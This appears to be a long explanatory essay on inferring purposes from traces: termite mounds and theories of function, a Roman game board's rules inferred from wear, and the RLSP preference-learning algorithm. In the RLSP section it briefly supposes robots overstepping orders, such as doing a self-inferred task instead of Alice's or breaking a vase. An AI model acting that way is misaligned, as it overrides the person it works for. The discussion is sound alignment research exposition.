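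Later work has supported the main result. Samuel Ocko and colleagues found in 2017 that the daily temperature cycle also drives ventilation in African mounds, and that wind matters only on very windy days or in brief gusts. Karibi-Botoye and colleagues think this may be the most accurate explanation so far and that it probably applies to mound-building termites generally, though mounds vary so much that many species remain to be tested. The airflow may also carry pheromone-like chemicals that trigger building, according to Harvard SEAS's *Constructing termite turrets without blueprint*. A termite can therefore help build a ventilation system just by responding to a local chemical, much as a beaver can make a pond by responding to a sound.

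### Testing a claim about function

Measuring airflow shows what a mound does, but biologists need other evidence to claim that ventilation is its function. They can compare builders in different conditions, alter a structure to see what goes wrong, or test whether it helps the builders survive.

Comparisons suggest that Turner's doubts about temperature do not hold for every species. In Ivory Coast, *Macrotermes bellicosus* builds thin-walled mounds with many ridges in hot savanna and thick-walled domes in cooler forest nearby. Karibi-Botoye and colleagues report that the thick walls conserve heat but also hinder gas exchange. If the mounds served only for ventilation, it would be hard to explain why forest termites build walls that make it worse. Forest and savanna also differ in other ways, such as humidity, so the comparison is not conclusive.

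In *Beaver in tidal habitat*, Hood (2026) examined why beavers build dams in river deltas on the Pacific coast of North America, even though high tides flood most of these dams completely. At low tide, undammed stretches of channel held only 9–15 cm of water, while pools behind dams averaged 51 cm. One explanation was that the dams keep lodge entrances underwater, but Hood also found dams in two channels that had no lodges. Beavers had dammed these once-deep channels only after they began to fill with sediment. Hood concluded that the dams' only possible function there was to let beavers swim at low tide. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two channels, but they do rule out lodge entrances as the full explanation.

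Accidental damage can test what a structure does. *Trinervitermes trinervoides* has its nest inside the mound, at ground level. When measuring instruments damaged one of these mounds, the nest temperature became unstable and fell until the termites made repairs. Empty mounds also help separate the effects of the structure from those of the colony. Karibi-Botoye and colleagues report that empty nests of *M. bellicosus* hold steady at about 27 °C, while occupied ones are near 30 °C, the best temperature for the fungus. The structure evidently reduces temperature swings, and the termites and fungus supply the last three degrees. A large colony produces 100 watts, or 8,640 kilojoules a day, which is slightly more than it takes to warm the mound by three degrees. A small colony produces about a tenth as much.

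Survival is the most direct test of whether deep water protects beavers, and the hardest to measure. In *Wolf Predation Likely Eliminated a Beaver Colony in a Drought‐Stressed Pond*, Diserens, Brzeziński and colleagues (2026) filmed a wolf killing a beaver on land in Poland, when drought had left the stream above and below the beaver's pond nearly dry. The pond then stayed empty for at least 18 months. They also cite an earlier study in which beavers made up 11% of the biomass that wolves ate in the wettest year and 41% in the driest. Both findings fit the idea that deep water offers protection, but Diserens and colleagues caution that drought might also make beavers easier to catch by weakening them in other ways. A stronger test would compare survival in ponds that differ mainly in depth.

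### What philosophers mean by function

However good their evidence, biologists need a definition of function to decide whether ventilation is the mound's function. In *Functions* (1973), the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. King and colleagues showed that ventilation is a consequence of the mound. Wright's account also requires that termites have mounds because mounds ventilate, which biologists cannot establish with a flow sensor.

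Ruth Millikan tied function more closely to ancestry in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). On her account, a thing's proper function is what its predecessors did that helps explain why more things of that kind came to exist. Termites inherit the behaviour that produces mounds rather than copying one mound from another. If earlier mounds helped colonies survive by ventilating them, ventilation is a proper function of mounds today, even of a mound whose tunnels have collapsed. Millikan can therefore say that the collapsed mound fails at its function. She could not say this if a thing's function were only whatever it currently did.

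Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) defines a part's function, without reference to its history, as what it contributes to some ability of a larger system that a researcher wants to explain. Ventilation is the mound's function in an explanation of how the colony breathes, and the measurements by King and colleagues provide most of the evidence needed to establish it. The usual objection is that this definition makes functions too easy to find. Cheetahs climb termite mounds to look for prey, so a mound also has a function in an explanation of how cheetahs hunt. Cummins could accept this, since his aim was to explain how systems work, not why their parts exist. But we shouldn't infer from the cheetahs' use of mounds that termites build them as lookout posts.

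In *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994), Peter Godfrey-Smith still defined a trait's function by its history, but he counted only the recent past. The function is whatever explains why selection has maintained the trait lately. Suppose, as an invented example, that mounds first spread because they kept floodwater out of nests, and that selection now maintains them because they ventilate. On Godfrey-Smith's account, the mound's function is ventilation, and keeping out floods explains only its origin. If selection stopped favouring mounds, they would eventually lose their function and become legacy structures. The same distinction matters for towns whose original reason for being where they are no longer holds.

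Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979) that a useful feature may not have arisen to serve any function. Their example was the cathedral of St Mark in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches, leaving tapering triangular spaces, which they called spandrels, where the arches meet. The mosaics in these spaces fit so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the building around them, but the spaces are a by-product of putting a dome on arches. Gould and Lewontin complained that when one explanation of a trait's usefulness fails, biologists tend to look for another instead of considering that the trait might be a by-product. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later objected that the architect could have filled those corners in other ways, so even the spandrels were partly a choice.

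The history of research on termite mounds looks a little like the pattern Gould and Lewontin described, in which one adaptive explanation replaces another, since biologists turned to gas exchange when the temperature-control explanation ran into problems. But King and colleagues measured the airflow and tested rival explanations of it. Steady temperature is a better candidate for a spandrel, or by-product, because any large heap of earth warms and cools slowly. For *M. michaelseni*, the surrounding soil already keeps the nest temperature fairly steady. The by-product explanation is less convincing for *M. bellicosus*, because it does not account for the thicker mound walls in the cooler forest.

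### Natural selection and what people want

Biologists have argued about mounds for more than sixty years, but on the historical accounts, the answer depends on which effects of earlier mounds helped colonies survive and reproduce. A termite's wishes, if it has any, don't matter. Natural selection seldom provides this kind of answer for human surroundings, such as why a particular shelf is at a particular height. *Niche construction in the human sciences* explains that cultural activities are typically not biological adaptations but products of more general ones, such as the ability to learn and use language. Dawkins likewise denied that buildings are extended phenotypes of their architects, because a successful building does not spread the architect's genes.

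Wright's account doesn't offer a substitute, although he meant it to cover artefacts as well as organisms. A corkscrew is in the kitchen drawer because it opens bottles, and people tend to keep things that work and throw away things that don't. But they also keep things out of habit or sentiment, or because nobody has cleared the drawer. Even when an object's function is obvious, a person's preference may not be. Eastgate's concrete floors function partly to cool the offices, but we can't infer from this whether someone at a particular desk is too cold.

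Some of the biologists' methods still work on people. An observer can compare the rooms of people with different jobs or budgets, or move a chair and see whether its owner moves it back. But measuring survival doesn't show whether someone has arranged a room well. A biologist can say that a mound has failed if it suffocates its colony, whatever the termites were responding to when they built it. When a woman fills her spare bedroom with a model railway and has nowhere to put her guests, whether she has spoiled the room depends on whether she would rather have the railway or the guests, not on any fact about survival or reproduction.

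## A Roman game board read from its scratches

Archaeologists can seldom watch people use the objects they dig up, so they infer how an object was used by comparing it with similar ones, noting where it lay and looking for marks of use. A museum in the Dutch city of Heerlen has a piece of limestone with lines cut into its top. It may be a Roman game board, but the pattern matches no known game. In 2026, researchers used computer players and the wear on the stone to work out what game people might have played on it.

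### From objects to purposes

In 1954 the British archaeologist Christopher Hawkes ranked what archaeologists try to infer from material remains by difficulty. He thought techniques were easy to infer, how people fed themselves fairly easy, communal organisation harder, and spiritual life hardest. A pot, for example, may show how hot the potter's fire was, but not whether she prayed first. Evans (1998), in *Historicism, chronology and straw men*, points out that Hawkes never called this ranking a ladder, though it became famous as the "ladder of inference". Hawkes also meant it only for periods without written history to draw on, essentially the Old Stone Age. For later periods he was happy to use texts, and thought, for instance, that records of fertility cults in the ancient Near East could help explain fertility symbols in prehistoric Europe.

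The Romans wrote about some of their games, but no surviving text describes one that fits the Heerlen stone, so the stone is closer to Hawkes's harder case than its date suggests.

In *Smudge Pits and Hide Smoking*, the American archaeologist Lewis Binford (1967) used records of more recent people to interpret 15 small pits from a farmstead in Illinois. Each was about 30 cm long and 34 cm deep, with charred corncobs at the bottom. Archaeologists had taken similar pits for food stores, postholes or ceremonial remains, and Binford himself had once suggested that the smoke kept mosquitoes away. He then found accounts of hide smoking from 13 Native American peoples, most of whom used a small hole in the ground. The Creek, for example, put corncobs on a fire in a hole to make thick smoke with little flame, then fastened a hide over it.

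Binford argued that a resemblance like this should only be the start of an investigation. In the accounts that gave a season, people smoked hides in spring and summer at their base camps. If the Illinois pits were for hides, similar pits should turn up mainly at camps where people lived in those months, perhaps along with needles for making clothes. He also recommended checking whether any other activity would leave the same kind of pit.

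Two years later, Patrick Munson found that some people had used such pits to blacken pottery with smoke, so the pits are an example of equifinality. Skibo, Schiffer and colleagues (2008), in *Smudge Pits and Hide Smoking*, a chapter that reuses Binford's title, report Binford's reply that the usual way to blacken pottery did not involve a pit. This helps his case, but how often people did each job also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten hide smokers dug a pit like this but only one in ten potters did. If a village smoked hides and blackened pots equally often, a pit is nine times as likely to come from smoking hides as from blackening pots. If it blackened pots nine times as often as it smoked hides, the two origins are equally likely.

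Skibo and colleagues also studied six similar pits on an island in Lake Superior, and asked why people would make them deep and narrow. That shape starves a fire of oxygen, so the fire smoulders with little tending. In some of the pits, the charred pine cones were still intact. This is good evidence that the diggers wanted smoke, but hide smokers and potters would both want it.

Even when archaeologists know which activity leaves which traces, the traces may have moved. Schiffer (1972), in *Archaeological Context and Systemic Context*, pointed out that an object can be procured, made, used, maintained and discarded in different places. If an arrowhead lies in a house beside an antler tool and tiny flakes of the same stone, somebody was probably making arrowheads there. An arrowhead in a rubbish heap shows only where somebody threw it away. People also take useful things with them when they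 leave a settlement, unless a catastrophe like the one at Pompeii prevents it. Burial and decay then alter what they left behind.

An object's use can also change. Schiffer used "recycling" for reworking an old object into a new one, and "lateral cycling" for passing an object on to a new user or activity with little alteration, as people do with second-hand furniture. Furlan (2026), in *Revising the concepts of systemic context and archaeological context*, adds that any place in use already contains things from many periods. Cicero, for example, had both old and new buildings around him in the Roman Forum. So even a room preserved exactly as its occupants used it would contain some things that their grandparents had chosen.

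When an object has had several uses, it is not obvious which of them is its purpose. One answer is the use its maker intended. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, argues instead that people interpret an artefact by asking what it would be best at, and that this is a more reliable guide than the maker's intention. Critics reply that people do rely on intentions in practice, and that intentions give simpler and more precise answers. Archaeologists often have no record of the maker's intention, so they have a practical reason to consider what an object would do well. But most objects would be good at several things that nobody used them for. The Heerlen stone, for example, weighs 3.38 kg and would work well as a doorstop. Wear is useful here because it depends on what people actually did with an object, whatever its maker intended.

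### The stone from Heerlen

Walter Crist, who studies ancient games, noticed the stone in the museum in 2020 and did not recognise the pattern of lines on it, according to Scientific American's *Rules of mysterious ancient Roman board game decoded by AI*. The lines roughly form a long octagon inside a rectangle. *Ludus Coriovalli* (Crist, Piette and colleagues, 2026) describes an oval block measuring 212 × 145 × 71 mm, with a smoothed top and a slightly bevelled edge. It is white limestone from Norroy in north-eastern France, which builders in the northern Roman provinces used for large pieces such as pillars and funerary monuments.

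Heerlen stands on the remains of the Roman town of Coriovallum, where people often reshaped old architectural stone in the late Roman period, from about AD 250. Crist and colleagues think somebody probably made this object from a piece of ornament, which would be recycling in Schiffer's sense. The choice of expensive-looking imported stone may therefore show what the original builder wanted, while the person who cut the lines may have just picked up a convenient block.

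The museum's records give Heerlen as the place of discovery and little else. Scientific American dates the find to around 1900. Popular Science's *Mystery stone is actually ancient Roman board game* dates it to 1984, but that is the year another researcher published the suggestion that the stone was for a game. Nobody knows whether it lay in a tavern, a barracks or a mason's yard. The anthropologist Jacqueline Meier told Science News' *AI helps archaeologists solve a Roman gaming mystery* that knowing more about its surroundings and possible playing pieces would allow more interpretations of its place in social life.

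Crist and colleagues considered several explanations besides a game:

- Builders in Coriovallum preferred a rougher local limestone for bricks, so a small imported block with work on every side is unlikely to be one.
- Roman architects did scratch drawings into stone, but the known examples are much larger, and these lines don't look like a plan.
- Stonemasons' guide marks were not for display, whereas somebody smoothed this surface, apparently so that people could see the lines.
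- The lines might have marked out tiles for a type of stone mosaic, but craftsmen usually cut the stone into thin plaques before shaping the tiles, and this block is too thick.

These arguments make a game board more likely, but an argument by elimination cannot rule out a use that nobody has thought of.

### Wear along the lines

Use-wear analysis is the study of damage that builds up on an object when other things rub, strike or cut it. Binford describes a stone scraper from Ice Age Europe that had a distinctive pattern of wear on its unshaped end. A scraper from the North American Plains had the same pattern and still had its wooden handle. Friction against a handle would explain both patterns, so the Ice Age scraper probably had a handle too.

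Roman players often used low, rounded pieces of glass or stone, which are easier to push along a board than to pick up. Pushing hard pieces across soft limestone should slowly wear it down. The largest pieces from Coriovallum are 20 mm across, so Crist and colleagues expected wear only within 20 mm of the lines. They found a visibly smoother band along one diagonal, with an edge parallel to the line and 16–18 mm from it. A detailed 3D model showed that the surface is generally lower around the other lines as well. Under a microscope, the grains in the smooth band were level, while those farther from the lines were as uneven as the ones on the underside.

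The band is wider than a 20 mm piece centred on a line would wear, since such a piece reaches only 10 mm to each side. If games caused the wear, the players must have moved their pieces rather loosely or used bigger ones.

Players would have worn the stone unintentionally, but the wear still helps narrow down what people did, because few activities would wear a stone along its lines. Grinding food or pigment would not, for example. Crist and colleagues still allow for a mason rubbing out guidelines, a craftsman using the lines to position objects while grinding them, or damage that followed the lines by coincidence after the stone went out of use. The craftsman explanation is pure speculation, because no one has documented such a process.

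### 130 ways to play

The diagonal had worn more than the other lines, so the researchers looked for rules that would make players use it more. They used Ludii, a program that can play many board games from descriptions of their rules. They searched its database for European games with no more than 20 positions for pieces and found two relevant types. In an alignment game, players try to get three pieces in a row. In a blocking game, a player tries to leave the opponent with no legal move. Scientific American calls tic-tac-toe a blocking game, but by this definition it is an alignment game. Blocking games are rare in Europe, so the researchers also included some played on larger boards.

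One of the blocking games was haretavl, a Scandinavian game in which three "dogs" usually try to trap one "hare". The researchers varied its rules by changing the number of pieces, where they started and who moved first. The lines on the stone are so imprecise that they could represent six different boards. Combining boards and rules gave 130 configurations, 112 of which were variants of haretavl.

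Two computer players then played each configuration 1,000 times, with one second per move. They chose moves using alpha-beta search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies and skips sequences that cannot change the decision. The researchers counted how often pieces travelled along each line of the board.

Much as in the cookie-crumb model, the method is to list the possible goals, simulate the behaviour each would produce and compare the simulated traces with the real ones. For the Heerlen stone, each set of rules gives the players their goal. A robot can also use this method to infer people's wishes from an unbroken vase.

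The left and right diagonals of a symmetrical board are equivalent for a computer player, but a right-handed person might favour the right one. To account for such habits, the researchers flipped some of the simulated games so that the patterns of movement agreed as closely as possible. This could make play look more lopsided than it was, but eight of the nine final matches passed with or without the flipping.

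To stay in the running, a configuration needed a diagonal that carried at least twice as much movement as the average line. If pieces moved along the average line 100 times, for example, they had to move along the diagonal at least 200 times. The researchers then examined each remaining configuration against more detailed criteria:

- The busy diagonal had to be one of the most-used lines and correspond to the worn one on the stone.
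- Only the side and bottom edges next to it could carry more movement, because the stone is too small to separate their wear from the diagonal's.
- The centre line, which has very little wear, could not carry more movement than average.
- Up to a third of the lines could go unused.
- Heavy movement beside the corner across from the diagonal was acceptable, since the microscope had revealed some wear there.

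All nine configurations that passed were blocking games. In seven, one player has four pieces and tries to trap the opponent's two. The other two games have three pieces against two.

Each of the six boards produced at least one match, so the wear does not show which one the maker meant to draw. Crist and colleagues lean towards a board that produced three of the nine matches. They interpret the lines outside its main rectangle as mistakes, and similar ones appear on other ancient boards. They also interpret the place where the central and diagonal lines meet as a single position, because one piece would cover three positions so close together and the players could argue about where it was.

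### How much the match proves

Because most of the candidates were blocking games, chance alone could easily have produced nine blocking games. Crist and colleagues don't calculate how easily, but a rough answer takes only a few lines. Suppose the type of game had no effect on whether a configuration passed, and nine of the 130 passed at random. The probability that all nine would be variants of haretavl is

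112/130 × 111/129 × … × 104/122 ≈ 0.25,

or about one in four. The probability that all nine would be blocking games of some kind is probably higher, because the other 18 configurations seem to include some too.

This calculation treats the variants as independent, but they are not. The seven games with four pieces against two differ mainly in details such as who moves first and where the pieces start. If one of them passes, similar ones are likely to pass too, so the nine matches amount to fewer than nine separate pieces of evidence. The wear did rule out 121 configurations, which suggests that it can distinguish between sets of rules. It is much weaker evidence against alignment games as a type, because at the overall pass rate of 7%, only about one of the 18 configurations outside the haretavl group would be expected to pass.

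Dennis Soemers, one of the researchers, told Popular Science that the team cannot be sure the Romans played in precisely that way, because if Ludii receives a pattern of lines like the one on the stone, "it will always find game rules". Matching the wear is a harder test than finding playable rules, but with 130 attempts, some configuration might match almost any pattern of wear. The researchers could check this by inventing patterns with the heaviest wear on other lines and counting how many match at least one of the same 130 configurations. If most do, the nine matches are poor evidence that the stone was a game board at all.

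The true game may also be missing from the list. The candidates came from games recorded in Europe, so a Roman game with no recorded descendants could not have been among them. The rules for the blocking games date from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Haretavl boards from tenth- or eleventh-century Dublin and fourteenth-century Latvia are some evidence of older blocking games, and Roman-era graffiti in Rome and Turkey match the boards of later blocking games from France, Italy and Greece. But a matching board doesn't prove that the rules were the same, since chess and draughts can be played on the same board.

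Antiquity's *AI simulation helps calculate the rules of an unknown Roman board game* (2026), the journal's announcement of the study, overstates the findings. It says the study indicates that the stone was "indeed a Roman board game" and pushes the evidence for blocking games in Europe back by several centuries. In the article itself, Crist and colleagues write only that the results *potentially* extend the history of blocking games, and that they cannot entirely rule out other uses of the stone.

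The computer players always try to win, while people also play for fun and respond to the company they are in. Crist and colleagues argue that this matters less in a small, simple game because people can play it nearly as well as a computer. That is reasonable for experienced players, but beginners might wear a board differently. People could also have played several games on the same stone. The Dublin and Latvian objects each have a haretavl board and a board for another game, nine men's morris. If the owners of the Heerlen stone alternated between games, its wear is a mixture and might not match any single set of rules.

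Testing the method on an old board with known rules would help with many of these doubts. If the simulations identified the right game from the wear on a nine men's morris board, for instance, their result for the Heerlen stone would be much more convincing. Researchers could also have people play a few thousand games with glass pieces on fresh limestone. Crist and colleagues note that others had suggested play leaves wear, but that nobody had studied it systematically.

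There is good evidence that something wore the stone along its lines, and the pattern is consistent with a family of blocking games. The exact rules are still unknown, and even they would only show how to win, not why people played. Two soldiers might have played for money, and two old friends for an excuse to talk. A mother might have played to keep her son quiet, and let him win because she wanted him to be happy.

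## A robot that infers wishes from an unbroken vase

In 2019, Shah and colleagues used a method to infer a person's wishes. Seven years later, researchers used much the same method to infer the rules of a game by simulating games for the Heerlen stone.

Until then, researchers who wanted machines to learn what people want had mostly relied on things people did in front of the machine, such as demonstrating a task or choosing the better of two attempts. Shah and colleagues added another source of information, the state of the world when someone switches the robot on, which takes no extra work to provide. Their paper brought the idea into AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It also presented Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), an algorithm they tested only in tiny simulated worlds.

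### A model of Alice

These worlds are gridworlds, boards of squares on which time passes in steps. Alice has been acting there for T steps when the robot arrives at time 0 and sees a single state, s₀. The robot doesn't know what Alice wants, but it knows every state the world can be in, every action she can take and the dynamics, so it can work out what any action would lead to.

Alice's reward for a state is a weighted sum of its features:

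r(s) = θ₁ × f₁(s) + θ₂ × f₂(s) + …

In the vase room, one feature counts broken vases, and others record whether someone is standing on a carpet or at a particular door. If the weight on broken vases were −5, Alice would lose five points at every step for each broken vase. The robot has to find these weights, written together as θ.

Alice is Boltzmann-rational, but she also plans ahead. The value Q of an action is the reward she gets now plus what she can expect to get later. In state s, she chooses action a with probability

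π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all her possible actions. To find how likely she is to follow a particular path, the robot multiplies the probabilities of her choices by the probabilities that the world responds as it does.

### Adding up the pasts

The robot never saw Alice's path, so it adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in the room it found:

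p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(path | θ)

RLSP looks for weights that make this sum large. Shah and Krasheninnikov introduce the search by describing a simpler method that would take far too long. For every possible reward function, the robot would simulate what Alice would have done, then keep the reward functions that lead to a room like this one. RLSP instead starts from one guess and improves it in rounds. In each round, it works out which small change to the weights would raise the probability fastest. This direction is the gradient:

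∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(path | s₀, θ) × ∇ ln p(path | θ)

The last term is the change the robot would make to its guess if it had watched Alice follow that path. The term before it is the probability that she followed it, given the room and the current guess. The robot therefore treats every possible past as a demonstration and weights each one by how likely it is.

In a world without chance events, the change for a single path is the features Alice met along it minus the features the robot expected her to meet. When chance events can occur, the formula includes a correction so that Alice gets no credit for a lucky result she could not have foreseen.

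In an invented example of one round, Alice has crossed the room once, by one of three equally long routes. The middle route breaks the vase, the left one crosses a carpet, and the right one crosses bare floor. The robot starts with all weights at zero, so it initially assigns each route a probability of 1/3. It then finds the vase intact.

- If she went left, she broke no vase where the robot expected 1/3 of one, and crossed one carpet where it expected 1/3. The changes are −1/3 for broken vases and +2/3 for carpets.
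- If she went right, she broke no vase and crossed no carpet. The changes are −1/3 and −1/3.

The two pasts are equally likely, so the average change is −1/3 for broken vases and +1/6 for carpets. The robot adjusts its weights in that direction, recalculates everything and repeats.

Without a prior, the weight on broken vases would keep falling indefinitely, because a stronger dislike of them always makes an intact vase slightly more probable. Shah and colleagues use a bell-shaped prior that pulls the weights towards zero. If its standard deviation is 1, the weights in the example settle at about −0.26 for broken vases and +0.14 for carpets.

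The positive weight on carpets is unwarranted, because Alice's carpet would look the same whether or not she liked it. But if she liked carpets, she would have a reason to take a route that happens to miss the vase. This would also explain why the vase is intact, so the robot gives it some probability. The same thing happened in Shah and colleagues' vase room, where most paths to Alice's door crossed a carpet.

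With five possible moves at each step, Alice can take about 95 trillion different paths in just 20 steps. RLSP avoids listing them by working one step at a time and keeping, for each state, a running total for all the paths that reach it. This technique, dynamic programming, still requires a list of every possible state, which nobody could write for a real kitchen.

Shah and colleagues also tried a version that samples many plausible sets of weights instead of finding the best one. They did not test it further because it was slower and noisier. But it would have shown how uncertain each weight was, and the robot could have used that to decide when to ask Alice.

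### Combining wishes with orders

If the robot simply maximised the reward it had inferred, it would usually do nothing, because that reward tends to give the highest score to the room as Alice left it. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, a later PhD dissertation, calls this a "status quo bias". But Alice presumably gave the robot an order because she wanted something to change. RLSP therefore adds the two rewards together:

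θ_final = θ_Alice + λ × θ_spec

Here θ_spec is the reward specified in the order, and λ sets how much it counts. The robot may break the vase to save a step if λ is too large, or ignore the order if λ is too small. Shah and colleagues tuned λ for RLSP and for the methods they compared it with. Tuning λ would be harder for a household robot, because judging whether a value works well requires knowing what Alice really wants.

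Adding the rewards doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of Alice, who tells the robot to clean her messy room when the inferred reward gives it no reason to. They would prefer the robot to notice the conflict and ask her.

The researchers also tried using the order as the prior for Alice's wishes, which performed about as well. This method assumes that what Alice wanted in the past probably resembles what she is ordering now. They point out that this is odd, because she is probably ordering something that her past actions did not achieve.

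A better solution might be to separate Alice's errand, such as going to the black door, from her standing rules, such as not breaking vases. The robot could then ignore the errand and follow the rules. Shah and colleagues suggest that data from many people might make this possible, since people have different errands but share most of the rules. RLSP does not separate the two.

### Penalties for making a difference

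Researchers had already proposed ways for a robot to avoid damage without learning what anyone wants. These methods, called impact penalties, take points away from the robot for changing things. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that they typically compare the robot's behavior with a baseline, often one in which it takes no action.

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with two such penalties. The simpler one penalises any difference between the room's current features and those the robot found on arrival. The other, relative reachability, comes from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018). It penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The penalty is small for moving a chair, because the robot can move it back, but large for breaking a vase, because the robot can never again reach any state in which the vase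 is whole.

Researchers have kept developing these methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so that a robot isn't penalized repeatedly for one mistake. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, in which a robot is penalized for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. The reasoning is that an action with large effects on many goals probably also has a large effect on the one people actually have. The 2026 method adjusts the size of the penalty as the system runs, which allows a mathematical guarantee about how often violations occur.

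A robot with an impact penalty has no model of Alice, so it can't be misled by a wrong one, but it also can't tell a change she would welcome from one she would hate.

### Vases, trains, apples and batteries

Shah and colleagues tested the methods in five small worlds, one of them with two different orders. Every order except the one in the easier battery task left out something Alice wanted. The table gives the results when the robot knew where Alice had started.

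| World | Order only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, complete order | succeeds | succeeds if the penalty is small | succeeds if the penalty is small | succeeds |
| Batteries, incomplete order | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
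| Vase far from Alice's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the first world, Alice tells the robot to go to the purple door, and the shortest path runs through a vase. The robot goes around the vase under every method except the one that follows the order literally.

The second world adds a toy train that runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The train's position is one of the features, and it changes constantly. A robot penalized for any change immediately breaks the train, because a broken train stays where it is. A robot using RLSP puts no weight on the train's position, because the position doesn't help explain the room as the robot found it.

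In the apple world, the robot's specified reward is zero whatever it does, so it has to infer a task. There are three apple trees and a basket. The basket was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples. The robot infers that Alice likes apples in baskets and dislikes them on trees, so it starts picking. It also gives a small positive weight to carrying an apple, which for Alice was only a way to get it into the basket, but this mistake does no harm here. Neither impact penalty could lead a robot to pick apples, because both only discourage it from changing things.

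Shah and colleagues are not sure people would want a robot to find tasks for itself. It might do the job it had inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

The toy train in the battery world can't be broken, but it stops after ten steps without a new battery. Alice began with two batteries and has put one in the train. In the easier version, the robot's orders are to keep the train running and to be at the purple door. In the harder version, its only order is to be at the door. The impact penalties count using up a battery as damage, so under them the robot lets the train stop in the harder version. With RLSP, the robot fetches the last battery for the train, then waits at the door.

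However, the robot also concludes that Alice dislikes batteries. One battery is gone and the train is running, which would be just as likely if she had wanted to get rid of the battery. The mistake doesn't show in this world, because the only way to dispose of a battery is to put it in the train, but it might show in a house with a bin.

These results show what RLSP can do, but not how often it would succeed. Shah and colleagues designed the worlds to display particular properties of the algorithm, and did not use the tests that Krakovna and colleagues had designed for relative reachability. Shah has explained that nobody had lived in the worlds of those tests before the robot arrived, so they contained no evidence of anyone's wishes. That is a fair reason, but it means the two methods were compared only in worlds that suited RLSP.

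### The vase Alice never passed

In the last world, Alice starts in the bottom left corner. The vase is nowhere near her shortest path to the black door, but it is on the robot's path to the purple door. Alice would have had to take a long detour to break the vase, so the weight on broken vases stays near zero, and the robot walks through it.

When the researchers didn't tell the robot where Alice had started, it avoided the vase. It now treated every starting state as equally likely, including one with Alice at the purple door. The shortest path from there to the black door runs through the vase, so an Alice who didn't care about the vase would probably have broken it. The intact vase was therefore some evidence that she did care, and this was enough to make the robot go around it.

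The robot's not knowing where Alice started had mixed effects in the other worlds. In the ordinary vase room, the penalty on broken vases shrank, because Alice would have had no chance to break one from many of the possible starting points. The robot also stopped wrongly inferring that she liked carpets, because many of the newly possible paths didn't cross any. In the apple world, the robot allowed that the basket might already have held an apple or two, so it thought Alice was less keen on apples, but it still picked them.

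Shah and colleagues say that knowing the starting point made RLSP "overfit" to the few paths consistent with it. That explanation fits the carpets well, but it doesn't quite fit the distant vase. If Alice started in the corner, the better-informed robot was right to learn nothing from the unbroken vase. It then wrongly acted as if Alice had told it she didn't mind the vase being broken.

The underlying problem is that RLSP gives only one best guess for each weight, so a weight of zero could mean either that Alice is indifferent or that the robot has no evidence. The sampling version might have helped, because it would have found a wide range of plausible weights for the distant vase. A cautious robot could then have gone round it or asked. Adding an impact penalty for things the robot has no evidence about would probably have worked too.

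### Two apples in a hundred steps

The robot also has to assume a value for T, the number of steps Alice has been acting. Shah and colleagues varied this assumption while the robot still did not know where she started.

If the robot assumes the person has been acting for too short a time, it learns little. Even if it knew exactly which one or two actions the person took, those actions could serve many different goals.

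If the robot assumes Alice has been acting for longer than she has, it still learns correctly what to avoid, because the vase seems to have survived for longer. But it gets worse at learning what she was trying to achieve. Suppose she needs five steps to pick an apple and put it in the basket (an invented figure), and the robot finds two apples there. Two is the most she could have gathered in ten steps. But if the robot assumes she had 100 steps, enough to gather 20 apples, it concludes that she hardly cares about them.

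In the battery world, if Alice had been there for 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th to put the battery in. Hardly any reward function explains such a delay, so the robot did worse.

The robot did no worse with a badly wrong T than if it had simply followed the order. Shah and colleagues warn that this may hold only in their gridworlds, since people in the real world make long plans that a robot might see only in part. A real home also has no single T. The owner may have arranged the flowers this morning and chosen the wallpaper 15 years ago, and the previous owner may have chosen the tiles.

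### Moving boxes, dust and carbon dioxide

Shah has given examples of how RLSP would go wrong outside a gridworld. In one, a robot arrives the day before Alice moves house, finds her living room full of boxes, and may conclude that she wants it that way. The error comes from an assumption in the mathematics that Alice's plans end when the robot arrives. This assumption comes from a method for learning from demonstrations, where it makes more sense because people usually finish what they are demonstrating. The researchers noticed the mistake when they had nearly finished, but kept the assumption because the algorithm worked well enough.

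A robot would make other errors if it didn't know how the world works. If it can tell dusty vases from clean ones but doesn't know that dust settles by itself, it will conclude that Alice went to some trouble to make her vase dusty. A robot that knew nothing about how the world changes could only preserve whatever patterns it saw. Shah suggests that it might try to stop people from putting up warning signs near cliffs, since most cliffs don't have them.

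Shah isn't very worried about this requirement, because a capable AI system would learn the world's dynamics anyway. That view looks stronger now than in 2019, since language models can already predict that dust settles and broken vases stay broken.

Choosing the features is harder. If a reward function could assign any value to any state, the best explanation of Alice's room would be that she wanted exactly this room, down to the dust. A short list of sensible features rules this out, but someone has to write that list. Shah was unsure whether a good list follows from facts about the world or already depends on human values. Lindner and Shah later replaced the handwritten features with learned ones.

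RLSP also can't discover preferences that no human effort has satisfied, such as the one for oxygen in the air. Shah adds that a robot might even mistake a by-product for a goal and infer that people want more carbon dioxide in the air, since they have been adding it for so long.

Finally, RLSP assumes that one person with fixed wishes made the room. If one housemate likes the heating at 17 °C and another likes it at 21 °C, they may settle on 19 °C, and the robot will treat them as one person, Alice, and infer that she prefers 19 °C. Wishes also change, so an exercise bike in the bedroom may be good evidence of what its owner wanted when they bought it, but not of what they want now.

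### What the method is for

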